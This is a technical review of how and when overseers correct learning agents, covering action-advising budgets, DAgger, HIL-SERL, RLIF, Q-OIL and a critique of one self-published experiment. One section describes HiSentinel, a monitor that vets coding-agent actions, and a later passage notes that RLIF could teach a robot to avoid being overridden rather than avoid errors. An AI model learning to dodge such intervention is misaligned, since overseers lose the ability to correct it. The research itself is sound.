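With a fixed threshold, the teacher can use up its budget too early, so Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas had the teacher learn when to advise. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the teacher chooses at every step whether to advise or stay silent. Its inputs include the student's state, the remaining budget, the student's progress through training and, in some versions, the action the student has announced. The teacher gets no reward for staying silent. When it advises, its reward is the value of the advised action minus the value of either the worst available action or the student's announced action. At the Pac-Man junction, advice to go up would earn 400 points if compared with the worst action, but only 20 if compared with the student's announced action of going right.

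They compared this method, Q-Teaching, with the older triggers in Pac-Man, using the same budget and length of training as before. The table gives the student's average score during training, measured in test games without advice. Both Q-Teaching rows use the worst action for comparison:

| How the teacher decided | Student with 16 features | Student with 7 features |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,485 | 3,080 |
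| Early advising | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| Importance advising | 2,027 | 3,162 |
| Q-Teaching, intended action unknown | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Mistake correcting | 2,086 | 3,430 |
| Q-Teaching, intended action known | 2,103 | 3,235 |

When the teacher wasn't given the student's intended action, Q-Teaching did not differ significantly from importance advising for either student. When the teacher was given it, mistake correcting did significantly better than Q-Teaching for the student with seven features. Mistake correcting spread its advice over about 240 episodes, while Q-Teaching used its whole budget in about 13, even though its teacher learned with the remaining budget as an input.

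The version that compared the advice with the student's announced action scored slightly lower than the version that used the worst action, although it should have wasted less advice on trivial mistakes. Fachantidis and colleagues suggest that the student's changing policy made the reward harder to learn from. They also point out that the teacher's values, like the chess engine's, are calculated as if the adviser will play the rest of the game. In a separate experiment, the teacher with the lowest score when playing alone was one of the most helpful to students.

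Q-Teaching stays within a hard budget across all of training and doesn't need a new threshold for each student. But the teacher first practised on 500 students. When it didn't know their intentions, this took about 18 to 23 episodes per student, or roughly 9,000 to 11,500 in total, before it advised the student it was meant to help. That much practice could be worthwhile for a game that teaches thousands of players, but it would hardly be worthwhile for a laboratory with one robot.

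### Asking when progress stops

SPARQ, the method in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, asks for help when learning stalls or gets worse. It judges progress by a number such as the average reward or the distance to the goal, and needs neither a trained teacher nor a measure of novelty. Its rule for when to ask isn't learned, and the rule's settings need tuning for each kind of task. After each request, SPARQ has to wait before it can ask again, and it stops asking when the budget runs out.

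The cube-picking experiment, where random requests worked just as well, was a weak test of this idea. Even without help, the robot succeeded 61% of the time. Asking at every step used only 26.6% of the budget, or 1.33 requests per successful episode, so the hard limit was never reached. These figures imply that episodes lasted only one or two steps, which left little room for timing to matter. The paper attributes the success of random requests to the simplicity of the task, in which help is about equally useful at many moments.

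For the gearbox robot, SPARQ might detect that training had stalled without identifying the step responsible. The paper suggests waiting for one or two typical episode lengths without improvement, which would be 30 to 60 steps. A request could then come while the robot was doing something easy. An agent that always succeeds can't improve either, so a lack of progress doesn't always mean it needs help. SPARQ still made some requests after the robot had mastered the cube task, and the paper recommends switching requests off at that point.

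### A monitor trained with hindsight

By the time trouble is visible, it is often too late to correct it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by language-model agents that work from a command line. In half the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16.

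HiSentinel, a monitor for coding agents, examines each action before the agent carries it out. It can allow the action, reject it and advise the agent to try something else, or pause until a person supplies missing information or permission. Only pausing requires a person, because the monitor gives the advice itself.

An action's result is the best evidence of whether it was a mistake, but the monitor has to decide before the result exists. Zhao and colleagues address this during training:

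1. **Labels.** A language model, GPT-5.5, examines recorded runs and labels actions with one of the three choices. People check the labels and reject about a quarter of the proposed interventions. Real questions that coding agents asked their users provide further examples of when to pause.
2. **A teacher with hindsight.** A large model learns to judge whether an intervention was warranted, using both the proposed action and what happened afterwards.
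3. **A monitor without hindsight.** A much smaller model learns from the labels and from the teacher's judgements, but sees only the task, the history and the proposed action. It learns from a judgement only if the teacher was right and knowing the outcome made it more confident in the right answer.

The small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, learned the labels well. On new examples from the same dataset, they scored 80 and 82 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the three choices. Without this training, the same models scored about 30 at best. The trained models did much worse on a separate collection of failed coding runs, identifying the exact step of the decisive error in 9.8% of cases and coming within one step in about 16%. These results still matched or beat those of every other method tested with models of the same size.

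Better recognition led to more completed tasks. Zhao and colleagues report gains of up to 14% on 50 programming tasks and up to 10% on 100 tasks with important details missing. If these are percentage points, the larger gain is seven tasks. The agents had the monitor during these tests, so the gains reflect their performance with its help.

HiSentinel doesn't count its interventions or account for how many times a person is willing to answer, so enforcing a fixed budget would require a separate counter and some way to rank the moments for pausing. Its labels would be a poor basis for that ranking, because each recorded run shows only what happened after the action the agent took. The labels can identify actions that led to failure, but not how much a correction would have raised the chance of success. Measuring that for the gearbox robot would require restarting it many times from the same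 state, half the time with the correction and half without.

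## How does a correction change what the agent learns?

A trigger determines only when the overseer steps in. Agents with different learning algorithms can learn quite different things from the same correction.

Suppose the gearbox robot tilts the shaft at step 16 and is about to push it down at step 17. The person takes over for that one step and straightens the shaft, and then the robot continues alone.

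### One correction, three learners

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions. The takeover adds one pair to the dataset $D$, made up of the state at step 17 and the straightening movement. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. If the robot would have straightened the shaft with a probability of 10%, this pair adds 2.3 to the loss. At 80% it adds only 0.22, so training makes the robot more likely to straighten a slanted shaft. But the loss contains no reward, so a bad correction would influence the robot just as strongly. The tilt at step 16 doesn't appear in it either. (If the overseer is a program, it can also pass on its probabilities for all the other actions, which this loss ignores.)

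A value learner treats the correction as one more experience. It stores the state, the action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, just as it does for the robot's own steps, and adjusts its Q-function to reduce

$$L_Q = \Big(Q(s,a) - \big[r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q(s',a')\big]\Big)^2.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The policy then learns to prefer actions with high Q-values. HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms, uses this approach (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*).

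Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the robot's estimated value for the state after the correction is 0.6. The target for straightening the shaft is then $0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.57$. If the robot's estimate for pushing down is 0.2, it will learn to choose straightening instead. If the person had moved the shaft the wrong way, the next state would have had a low value, and so would the target for that move. A value learner can therefore learn not to repeat a bad correction, but only once its estimates are accurate enough to tell that the correction was bad.

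The third kind of learner uses the fact that the person intervened at all. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, then applies ordinary value learning to these rewards, with no reward for the task itself. In the example, the tilt at step 16 gets the −1, and the robot learns to avoid actions that lead to interventions. The correction doesn't have to be good. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies the driver learns to brake late, whereas RLIF teaches it to avoid getting into that situation.

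### States that demonstrations leave out

A person could also demonstrate the whole task in advance and have the robot imitate the recordings. But a skilled person rarely slants the shaft, so the recordings hardly ever show how to straighten it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and proposed a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation).

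Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of an episode, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert at a rate $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square of the episode length appears because an early error can lead to errors on every later step. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of making its first error at each step, and every step after that is also an error. It then spends an average of 4.2 steps in error in a 30-step episode and 15.2 in a 60-step episode, so doubling the length multiplies the average by 3.6. If the robot could recover after one step, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.6.

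DAgger collects labels in the states that the robot itself reaches. The robot runs its current policy, the expert labels every state it visited with the right action, and the robot retrains on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the data from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. But if an error is permanent, such as a robot cracking the housing, $u$ may grow with $T$, and the bound is again quadratic.

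Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a careless driver falls off. With cloning alone, more laps of expert driving brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance, and its recordings never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's player got stuck too, but the expert then labeled those states with the action it would take.

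### What a small budget does to the guarantee

DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert labels every visited state, over a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. Labeling every state in 100 gearbox episodes would take 3,000 labels. A person who intervenes twice per episode would supply 200 labels in those episodes and need 1,500 episodes to reach 3,000. The racing program had received about 15,000 labels by the time it stopped falling.

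Having fewer labels mainly slows learning down. Which states get labeled matters more, because $\epsilon_N$ is an average over all the states the robot encounters. Labels at randomly chosen steps would be a fair sample of those states. A trigger that fires only in dangerous-looking states gives a biased sample, and the robot could match the person perfectly there while making errors everywhere else. Giving more weight to corrections from states where the trigger rarely fires could remove this bias, but not for states where it never fires. The triggers that make each correction more useful therefore also remove the guarantee. They can still be better than correcting at random, since the guarantee concerns the worst case and a good trigger may do much better in practice.

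An intervention also changes which states the robot visits next, whereas the expert can label a state without touching the controls. If the person straightens the shaft at step 17, the robot may spend the rest of the episode in states it would never have reached alone. Ross and colleagues consider an expert who takes control at each step with probability $\beta$, and show that this changes the distribution of visited states by at most $2T\beta$, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 2. The bound is therefore informative only if $\beta$ is below $1/T$, or less than one intervention per episode on average. Two random interventions in 30 steps give a bound of 4, which is uninformative because the difference can never exceed 2.

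The guarantee also requires the average of $\beta$ over all rounds to approach zero. Using the full cap in every episode violates this condition, but a person can meet it by intervening less as the robot improves.

### How HIL-SERL uses corrections

HIL-SERL gives scarce corrections more weight in training by storing them twice. One memory begins with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other holds everything that happens during training. Corrections go into both, but the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its examples from each memory.

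For the gearbox robot, 20 demonstrations would fill the first memory with up to 600 steps. After 100 episodes with two corrected steps each, the first memory would hold 800 steps and the second 3,000. A corrected step would then appear in training nearly five times as often as one of the robot's own steps.

Luo and colleagues trained robots to insert memory cards, assemble furniture and fit a timing belt, among other tasks. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt took six. The robots reached a 100% success rate on every task. Behaviour cloning with the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%, ranging from 2% on the timing belt to 95% on clipping a cable into place.

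The comparison is strong evidence that the robots benefited from practising with rewards. It doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections, because the cloned policies had no such practice. For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the robot had 30 demonstrations and no corrections, and it still reached 100% success. The operators also had no fixed budget, and they intervened often at first and less as the robot improved.

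*UniIntervene++*, a successor to the stall detector *UniIntervene*, keeps HIL-SERL's learning rule but automates most of the human help. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses HIL-SERL as a baseline on five real-robot tasks. Later experiments have not always reproduced HIL-SERL's perfect scores. In the *UniIntervene++* experiments, it averaged 83.7% over five tasks, with a human intervention rate of 54%.

### When a rescue hides an error

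A rescued episode can teach the robot to repeat the error that made the rescue necessary. In the earlier example, the robot threads the shaft at a slant and succeeds half the time, although a straight approach would succeed 90% of the time. If the person rescues every slanted attempt that is about to fail, and the software records each of these episodes as a success, slanting appears to work every time. A learner that credits each action with the outcome of its episode will then prefer slanting to the straight approach.

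A small budget limits this distortion. If the person rescues only slanted attempts, they must rescue more than four in five of the failures before slanting looks better than the straight approach. Rescuing half the failures of both approaches shrinks the straight approach's apparent lead from 40 percentage points to 20.

The one-step update in $L_Q$ offers some protection because its target for the tilt at step 16 depends on what the robot's own policy would do at step 17, not on the person's rescue. If the robot has learned that pushing down a slanted shaft usually fails, the tilt gets a low value even in a rescued episode. But the rescue prevents the robot from experiencing that failure, so the neural network may overestimate the value of pushing down because that action resembles the successful correction.

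Luo and colleagues warn operators of HIL-SERL against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success. Such interventions inflate the value estimates, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. The team found that robots improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot to explore.

RLIF deals with the problem more directly, because it penalises the action before the rescue even if the episode ends well. *Res-HIL* similarly penalises several steps before a takeover. The table gives some of RLIF's results in simulation, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which the person takes over instead of labelling every state, and the robot clones the corrections.

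| Task, with the overseer's own score | RLIF, interventions at errors | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen, about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Turning a pen, about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walking, about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walking, about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |

With a weak overseer, RLIF did far better than cloning, provided that the interventions came at the right moments. Unusually, the simulated overseer could be very poor at the task yet use a separate value function to judge whether its action was better than the robot's. It intervened with a probability of about 95% when its action was better by some margin. When Luo and colleagues made the overseer's judgement less accurate, the trained policies got worse. They also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot, which learned to insert a tightly fitting peg with a 100%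 success rate in about 20 minutes.

The theoretical claim that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger is based on the upper bound on RLIF's shortfall being no larger than DAgger's. This doesn't show that RLIF will do at least as well on a given task, since a method can do much better than its upper bound.

A hard budget causes a further problem for RLIF. If the robot makes errors at steps 4, 17 and 28 and the person has two interventions, the third error earns a reward of 0, the same as a good action, because the person has no interventions left. The simplest fix is to exclude from training any steps after the budget runs out, but then the robot learns nothing about the end of the task from episodes that exhaust the budget. Since RLIF rewards the absence of interventions, the robot might also learn to avoid being overridden instead of avoiding errors.

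Rewarding the corrections themselves would create the opposite problem. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, add a bonus $b$ to every corrected step to encourage the robot to explore where the person led it. With a single Q-function, the bonus would spread backwards. If the bonus for straightening the shaft were 0.5, tilting it could become worth up to 0.475 more, because a tilted shaft offers a chance to collect the bonus. They therefore train two Q-functions. One learns only from the task reward, and the other uses the target

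$$r_t + b\,m_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q_{\text{task}}(s_{t+1},a'),$$

where $m_t$ is again 1 at an intervention and 0 otherwise. The robot chooses its actions with the second function, but the future value comes from the first, so the bonus stays on the corrected step. In a small navigation task, a program with one Q-function got stuck before reaching the goal, while a program with two learned an efficient route. On simulated robot tasks, the version with two functions worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas the version with one got worse as the bonus grew.

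*UniIntervene++* regularly makes the robot act without help for part of an episode and compares its progress with a demonstration. It relies on this comparison, rather than on rescued episodes, to decide how much help the robot still needs.

### Advice that outlasts the budget

A learner can also store the corrections and use them after the budget has run out. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to do this in deep reinforcement learning. Their student used early advising until it had used up its budget of 10,000 pieces of advice. It then trained a separate network by behaviour cloning to predict the teacher's advice, and that network advised the student for the rest of its exploration.

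The copy might give bad advice in states that the teacher's advice never covered. To estimate the copy's uncertainty, the student ran it 100 times on the same state, each time with a random fifth of the inputs to some layers switched off, and measured how much the outputs varied. The student followed the copy only if the variation was below a threshold, only in half the episodes, and only at steps where it would otherwise have explored.

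The researchers tested this on three Atari games, with 3 million steps of training and three runs per game. They also recorded what the real teacher would have advised, without showing it to the student. The scores come from test games with no advice:

| | Enduro | Freeway | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the student reused advice | 67,000 | 105,000 | 73,000 |
| Reused advice that matched the teacher | 54% | 85% | 68% |
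| Final score, no advice | 1,022 | 26.9 | −2.8 |
| Final score, advice without reuse | 1,096 | 30.4 | 6.7 |
| Final score, advice with reuse | 1,113 | 31.3 | 13.4 |

The student followed the copied advice seven to ten times as often as it had received real advice. This clearly helped in Pong. In Enduro, the student learned faster, but the difference in final scores was small compared with the variation between runs.

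The student did well in Enduro even though nearly half of the reused advice differed from the teacher's. The reused advice replaced only exploratory actions, so the alternative was usually a random move. The student also learned from rewards, so it could discover that some advice was bad.

On a physical robot, such errors could be more serious. Suppose every correction the gearbox robot received was for a shaft leaning to the right. If the shaft later leans to the left, the camera image may look similar enough for the copy's uncertainty to stay low, and its advice would push the shaft further over. The uncertainty check can fail here because it measures how similar a state is to those the network was trained on, not whether the old advice still applies.

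In a second study that year, *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, İlhan and colleagues also used the copy to decide when to ask. The student requests advice when the copy is uncertain and otherwise reuses the copy's advice, so it doesn't spend its budget on questions the teacher has effectively answered. The uncertainty threshold no longer needs tuning by hand. After each round of training, the program measures the copy's uncertainty in the advised states where it correctly predicts the teacher's advice, and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of those values. In five Atari games, the method matched or beat its main competitors.

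These budgets were a tiny share of training, about 0.3% of steps in the first study. But 10,000 pieces of advice is fifty times the 200 corrections the gearbox robot gets in 100 episodes. The advice also came from a program that had trained on each game for 10 million steps.

### How good are people's corrections?

Teegavarapu and colleagues asked eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, to supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the about 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs. The researchers separately trained a reference Q-function for each task to judge the corrections.

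According to this reference, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Of whole takeovers, 30.1% left the robot further from the goal than it was when they began.

The researchers also estimated how long the task would take after each action, relative to the best action in the same state. The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. People may do worse in corrections because they take over mid-movement, often from an awkward position. These averages can be misleading, however, because a few wasted steps near the goal produce a very large ratio.

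The reference may also score the participants too low. There can be several good ways to grasp an object, and the reference learned to assign high values to the ones it had practised. A person who began a different but equally good grasp could get a low score. Some of the corrections scored as bad may have been good moves in another plan. Cloning them could still cause problems, since the robot might learn the beginning of one grasp and the end of another.

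The study also casts doubt on RLIF's assumption about timing. The robot's action just before a takeover was hardly worse, relative to the best available action, than its actions at other times. People tended to step in when the robot had made little progress for a while. RLIF may therefore often penalize an action that was no worse than the ones before it. The study's protocol may partly explain this pattern, because participants intervened when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress.

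In another experiment, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. HG-DAgger had some success, and Q-OIL did best. RLIF had outperformed HG-DAgger in the earlier simulations, where the overseer's timing was nearly ideal. The new experiment used only four people and short training runs, so it doesn't show that RLIF would fail with more training.

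Cloning works well if the corrections are good. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a simulated overseer that always succeeded at the task, HG-DAgger performed comparably to their own method, Q-OIL, but it did worse than Q-OIL as the overseer became less reliable. Q-OIL still includes a cloning term because, early in training, even an imperfect correction is usually a better guide than random exploration, but the term's weight is only about 0.1. The rest of the policy update depends on the estimated values, and the bonus has less influence as interventions become rare.

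The participants had no limit on how often they could intervene, and they controlled about a fifth of all steps. A person with only two interventions per episode might save them for moments when they were sure what to do, so their corrections could be better than the participants'. But if the gearbox robot's 200 corrections were of the same quality as the participants', between 60 and 96 of them would be no better than what the robot was about to do, and behaviour cloning would copy them all.

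## What happened when the budget per episode was varied?

Lee and Morgan (2026) directly tested how many corrections per episode an agent needs in training if it must later work alone. They allowed an overseer at most $B$ corrections in each training episode, then tested the trained agent without any. A budget of one correction helped a great deal, but budgets of two, four or eight helped hardly any more. Lee and Morgan's explanation for this plateau doesn't fit their results, which suggest a different one.

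### A self-published prototype

The experiment is a prototype, published only as a PDF on Lee's personal website. The site doesn't list it among its research papers, but those papers come from a template by another researcher, Jon Barron, so they aren't evidence of Lee's own record.

The paper's bibliography gives the wrong title and authors for *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) and the wrong co-authors for *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). It also omits earlier work on advice budgets, including İlhan and colleagues' study of teams. These problems don't affect the experiment's results, but they make the paper an unreliable guide to the history of the subject.

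### Six critical states in 32 steps

Each episode has 32 steps and six critical states, and the agent succeeds if it passes at least four of the six. It trains for 512 episodes and is then tested on 256. Lee and Morgan repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds, which are different starting points for the random number generator.

A trigger scores each state and spends the budget on those that score well. Lee and Morgan tell it which states are critical, so it doesn't have to find them. They compare this targeted schedule with a forced one, which spends the budget on the earliest steps of every episode, whatever happens there. The table gives the success rates in the test:

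| Corrections allowed per training episode | Targeted at critical states | Forced onto the earliest steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 61.9% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 64.5% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 63.7% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 64.7% | 61.9% |

The last column is the best evidence in the paper that targeting matters. With a budget of four, the forced schedule made 2,048 corrections over training, and the agent did no better than with no corrections. The targeted schedule made a quarter as many and raised success by almost 59 percentage points. An overseer who corrects at the wrong moments can therefore waste every correction. However, the important states in this task are clearly distinct from the rest, and the trigger was given this distinction in advance. In the Pac-Man experiments, where the teacher had to estimate which states were important, the gain from better timing was much smaller.

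The differences among the targeted budgets are small enough to be noise. If each seed had its own 256 test episodes, each success rate comes from 1,280 episodes, and the 2.8-point gap between one correction and eight has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 6.5 points. Differences between training runs would widen the interval. The extra corrections may have had a modest benefit or none.

A plateau this abrupt is unusual. In the four-step example, the second intervention was still worth more than three quarters as much as the first. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, about one intervention per task seemed to work nearly as well as constant help, but in that study the agent still had help during the test.

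Part of the reason is that the smallest budget was already large. One correction per episode adds up to 512 over training, and the rise from 3.1% to 61.9% happened somewhere between zero and 512 corrections. Perhaps 50, or even five, would have been enough. At the other end, a budget of eight per episode was more than the targeted trigger needed to cover all six critical states.

### Why a guaranteed pass doesn't explain the result

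According to Lee and Morgan, the jump at $B=1$ occurs because one correction guarantees that the agent passes one critical state. The agent then needs to pass only three of the remaining five, which is much easier than passing four of six.

The reported success rates come from a test without corrections, where no pass is guaranteed and the agent still needs four of six. The explanation above would be reasonable for performance with corrections, but it doesn't fit this test.

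The arithmetic is also wrong. If the agent passes each of the other five states half the time, it has a 50% chance of passing at least three of them, not 62%. The same reasoning gives the wrong results for the other budgets. An agent that passes each state half the time would succeed in 34% of episodes with no corrections (the reported figure is 3.1%), 69% with two guaranteed passes (64.5% reported), and 100% with four (63.7% reported).

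One can instead ask how often the trained agent must pass each critical state on its own. Let $p$ be this chance, and assume that it is the same for all six states and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of passing at least four is

$$15p^4(1-p)^2 + 6p^5(1-p) + p^6,$$

where the three terms are the chances of passing exactly four, five and six. For a success rate of 61.9%, $p$ must be about 64%. For 64.7%, it must be 65%. The agent trained without corrections succeeds in 3.1% of episodes, which corresponds to passing each critical state about 24% of the time.

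One correction per episode seems to have raised the chance of passing a critical state from roughly a quarter to nearly two thirds. Because success requires passing four of six critical states, the success rate jumped by much more. Further corrections barely changed the chance of passing a critical state.

The 64% is an average, and the agent may handle some critical states much better than others. If it always passed three of them and passed the other three 24% of the time, it would succeed in about 56% of episodes, close to the reported rate. The success rate for whole episodes therefore doesn't show whether the agent is moderately good at every critical state or has mastered half of them.

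The same formula shows that a larger budget could greatly increase the agent's success rate when the overseer is there to help, while barely changing it when the agent acts alone. Suppose the agent passes each state 64% of the time and every correction guarantees a pass. With the overseer present, it would succeed in 75% of episodes with one correction, 86% with two and all of them with four. Someone watching training with a budget of four could therefore have seen the agent succeed every time, although it succeeded in only 63.7% of test episodes, where it had no help.

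### Two schedules with exactly the same result

The forced schedule with eight corrections and the targeted schedule with one have the same success rate to four decimal places, which over 1,280 test episodes means the same number of successes. Two equally good agents tested on separate sets of episodes would match this closely only about once in 60 times. More likely, the two agents learned the same thing and were tested on the same episodes.

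This would happen if the first eight steps of every episode contained exactly one critical state. The forced schedule would correct that state and seven steps that don't matter. The targeted schedule, limited to one correction, would correct the same state because it is the first critical one in the episode. Both agents would then have 512 examples from that state, and the other 3,584 corrections in the forced schedule would have taught nothing useful.

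The lower forced budgets had no effect, which fits this account if the first four steps contain no critical state, as is probably the case. The critical states also seem to fall at the same or similar positions in each episode. If Lee and Morgan had scattered six critical states at random over 32 steps, the first four steps would have included at least one in 58% of episodes. The forced schedule with $B=4$ would then have corrected a critical state in about 300 training episodes, and the agent should have learned something from them. Evenly spaced critical states would explain the pattern well, because six of them over 32 steps would be about five steps apart.

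If this reconstruction is right, the agent also transferred what it learned from one critical state to others. If 512 corrections had taught it to pass the first critical state every time but left the other five at 24%, it would have succeeded in only about 9% of episodes. To reach 62%, it must have improved at states where nobody had corrected it.

That would also explain the plateau. If the six critical states look much alike to the agent, and the same kind of action is right in all of them, then correcting the agent in one teaches it what to do in the others, and correcting it in a second or a sixth only repeats the lesson.

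The gearbox robot probably wouldn't show the same plateau. Gripping a gear teaches a robot little about threading a shaft, so if a person always corrected step 4, the robot wouldn't improve at step 17. A second correction per episode could teach it something new. The plateau may therefore depend on how similar the critical states are, and Lee and Morgan's result doesn't establish that one correction per episode is enough for other tasks.

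### Two changes that made no difference

Lee and Morgan also tried two ways of getting more from the corrections. The first was to train the agent to match the overseer's probabilities for all the actions, not just the action the overseer chose. This brought no improvement. The method is a form of distillation, which Hinton and colleagues used to compress the knowledge of many neural networks into one.

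The overseer's probabilities are useful when they contain information that its chosen action leaves out. If the overseer gives 55% to one action and 43% to another, the agent can learn that the second is nearly as good. If it gives 97% to the right action and 1% to each of three others, matching its probabilities is almost the same as copying its choice. In a task where only one action gets the agent past a critical state, the probabilities may add little to the choice itself. The null result therefore doesn't count against the method in tasks with several reasonable actions.

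The second change was to collect corrections in repeated rounds and retrain the agent between them, as in DAgger. This made no difference either.

Repeated rounds help when retraining takes the agent into new states, as it did for DAgger's racing program. In Lee and Morgan's task, the agent may meet the same six critical states however well it plays, in which case a second round would produce the same examples as the first.

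Work on physical robots suggests that rounds can be valuable when the errors do change. *I3L* (2026) describes robots that move around and handle objects with their whole bodies, while a person takes over when needed. It used four rounds of 25 episodes, with retraining between rounds. From the first round to the last, the average number of takeovers per episode fell by 63.4%, and the share of time under human control fell by 69.5%. The final policies succeeded without help in at least 90% of attempts on every task. In later rounds, the remaining corrections mostly dealt with difficulties specific to each task.

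Those figures alone don't show how much retraining between rounds contributed, because the later policies also had more corrections to learn from. There was also no fixed cap, so the operators could respond to whatever the current policy got wrong. But the contrast with Lee and Morgan makes sense, because a new round of corrections can teach a robot more if its latest policy has brought it to a new difficulty.

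### Early in the episode and early in training

The failure of the forced schedule can be reconciled with the good results for early advising in other experiments. İlhan and colleagues based their advice-reuse method on early advising because it performs very well in deep reinforcement learning, especially with small budgets. But their budget covered the whole of training, so the teacher could advise at every step of the first episodes. They note that a student that consistently follows the teacher is more likely to reach critical states that it would rarely find by exploring.

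Lee and Morgan's forced schedule starts again in every episode and stops after $B$ steps, so with a budget of four it repeats the same harmless opening 512 times. If the overseer had the same 512 corrections as a targeted budget of one but could use them at any time, they could control the first 16 episodes completely, including all six critical states in each. That would give 96 critical corrections. This could work well, because examples from critical states were what mattered in the experiment.

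The poor result therefore comes from combining a cap on corrections per episode with a rule that uses them up immediately. This is a good reason to avoid that combination when the start of a task is easy, but it isn't evidence against giving most of the help early in training.

### The missing comparison with random timing

Lee and Morgan claim in the abstract that targeted corrections work better than corrections at random moments. They include no result for random timing in any of their tables, so the paper does not support the claim.

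Random timing could do well in this task. Six of the 32 steps are critical, so a random correction falls on one of them 18.75% of the time. With one correction per episode ($B=1$), the agent would get about 96 examples from critical states over 512 episodes, the same number as from 16 fully controlled episodes. With eight ($B=8$), it would get about 768, more than the targeted schedule supplied at $B=1$. Random timing with $B=8$ should therefore reach roughly the same plateau, unless the corrections at non-critical steps do harm. With $B=1$, the result depends on whether 96 examples are enough.

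The cube-picking experiment in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* shows why selective methods need to be compared with random ones. Without that comparison, the experiment's selective method would have looked more successful than it was.

How a random schedule chooses its steps also matters. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, by İlhan and colleagues, compared no advice, early advice and random advice with a budget of 25,000 pieces of advice over 5 million steps. The random student asked for advice with a probability of one half at each step until the budget ran out. It would use up the budget in about the first 50,000 steps, or 1% of training, so it was another early schedule. For a cap per episode, choosing $B$ of the 32 steps at random before each episode starts would be better.

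### Separating timing, number and variety

Targeted and forced corrections in this experiment differ in their timing, in how many examples they provide from critical states, and in whether those examples come from one state or six. The following schedules would separate these effects. The counts assume that the agent meets all six critical states in every episode and that the reconstruction of their positions is right.

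| Schedule over 512 training episodes | All corrections | From critical states | Critical states covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critical state in every episode | 512 | 512 | 1 |
| One critical state per episode, chosen at random | 512 | 512 | 6 |
| One step per episode, chosen at random | 512 | about 96 | 6 |
| Every step of the first 16 episodes | 512 | 96 | 6 |
| One random critical state in each of 96 episodes | 96 | 96 | 6 |

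The first two schedules use the same number of critical corrections and differ only in variety. If the agent does equally well with both, what it learns in one critical state applies to the others. To measure the effect of the number of corrections, one could use the second schedule in fewer and fewer episodes and find where success starts to fall, which would fill the gap between 0 and 512 corrections.

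The last three schedules provide about the same number of critical examples from the same six states. The schedule that controls the first 16 episodes provides them all at the start of training, while the other two can spread them throughout training. If early and spread-out corrections led to different results, that would be evidence that timing itself matters. If the agent did as well with 96 targeted corrections as with 512 random ones, targeting would cut the overseer's work by more than four fifths.

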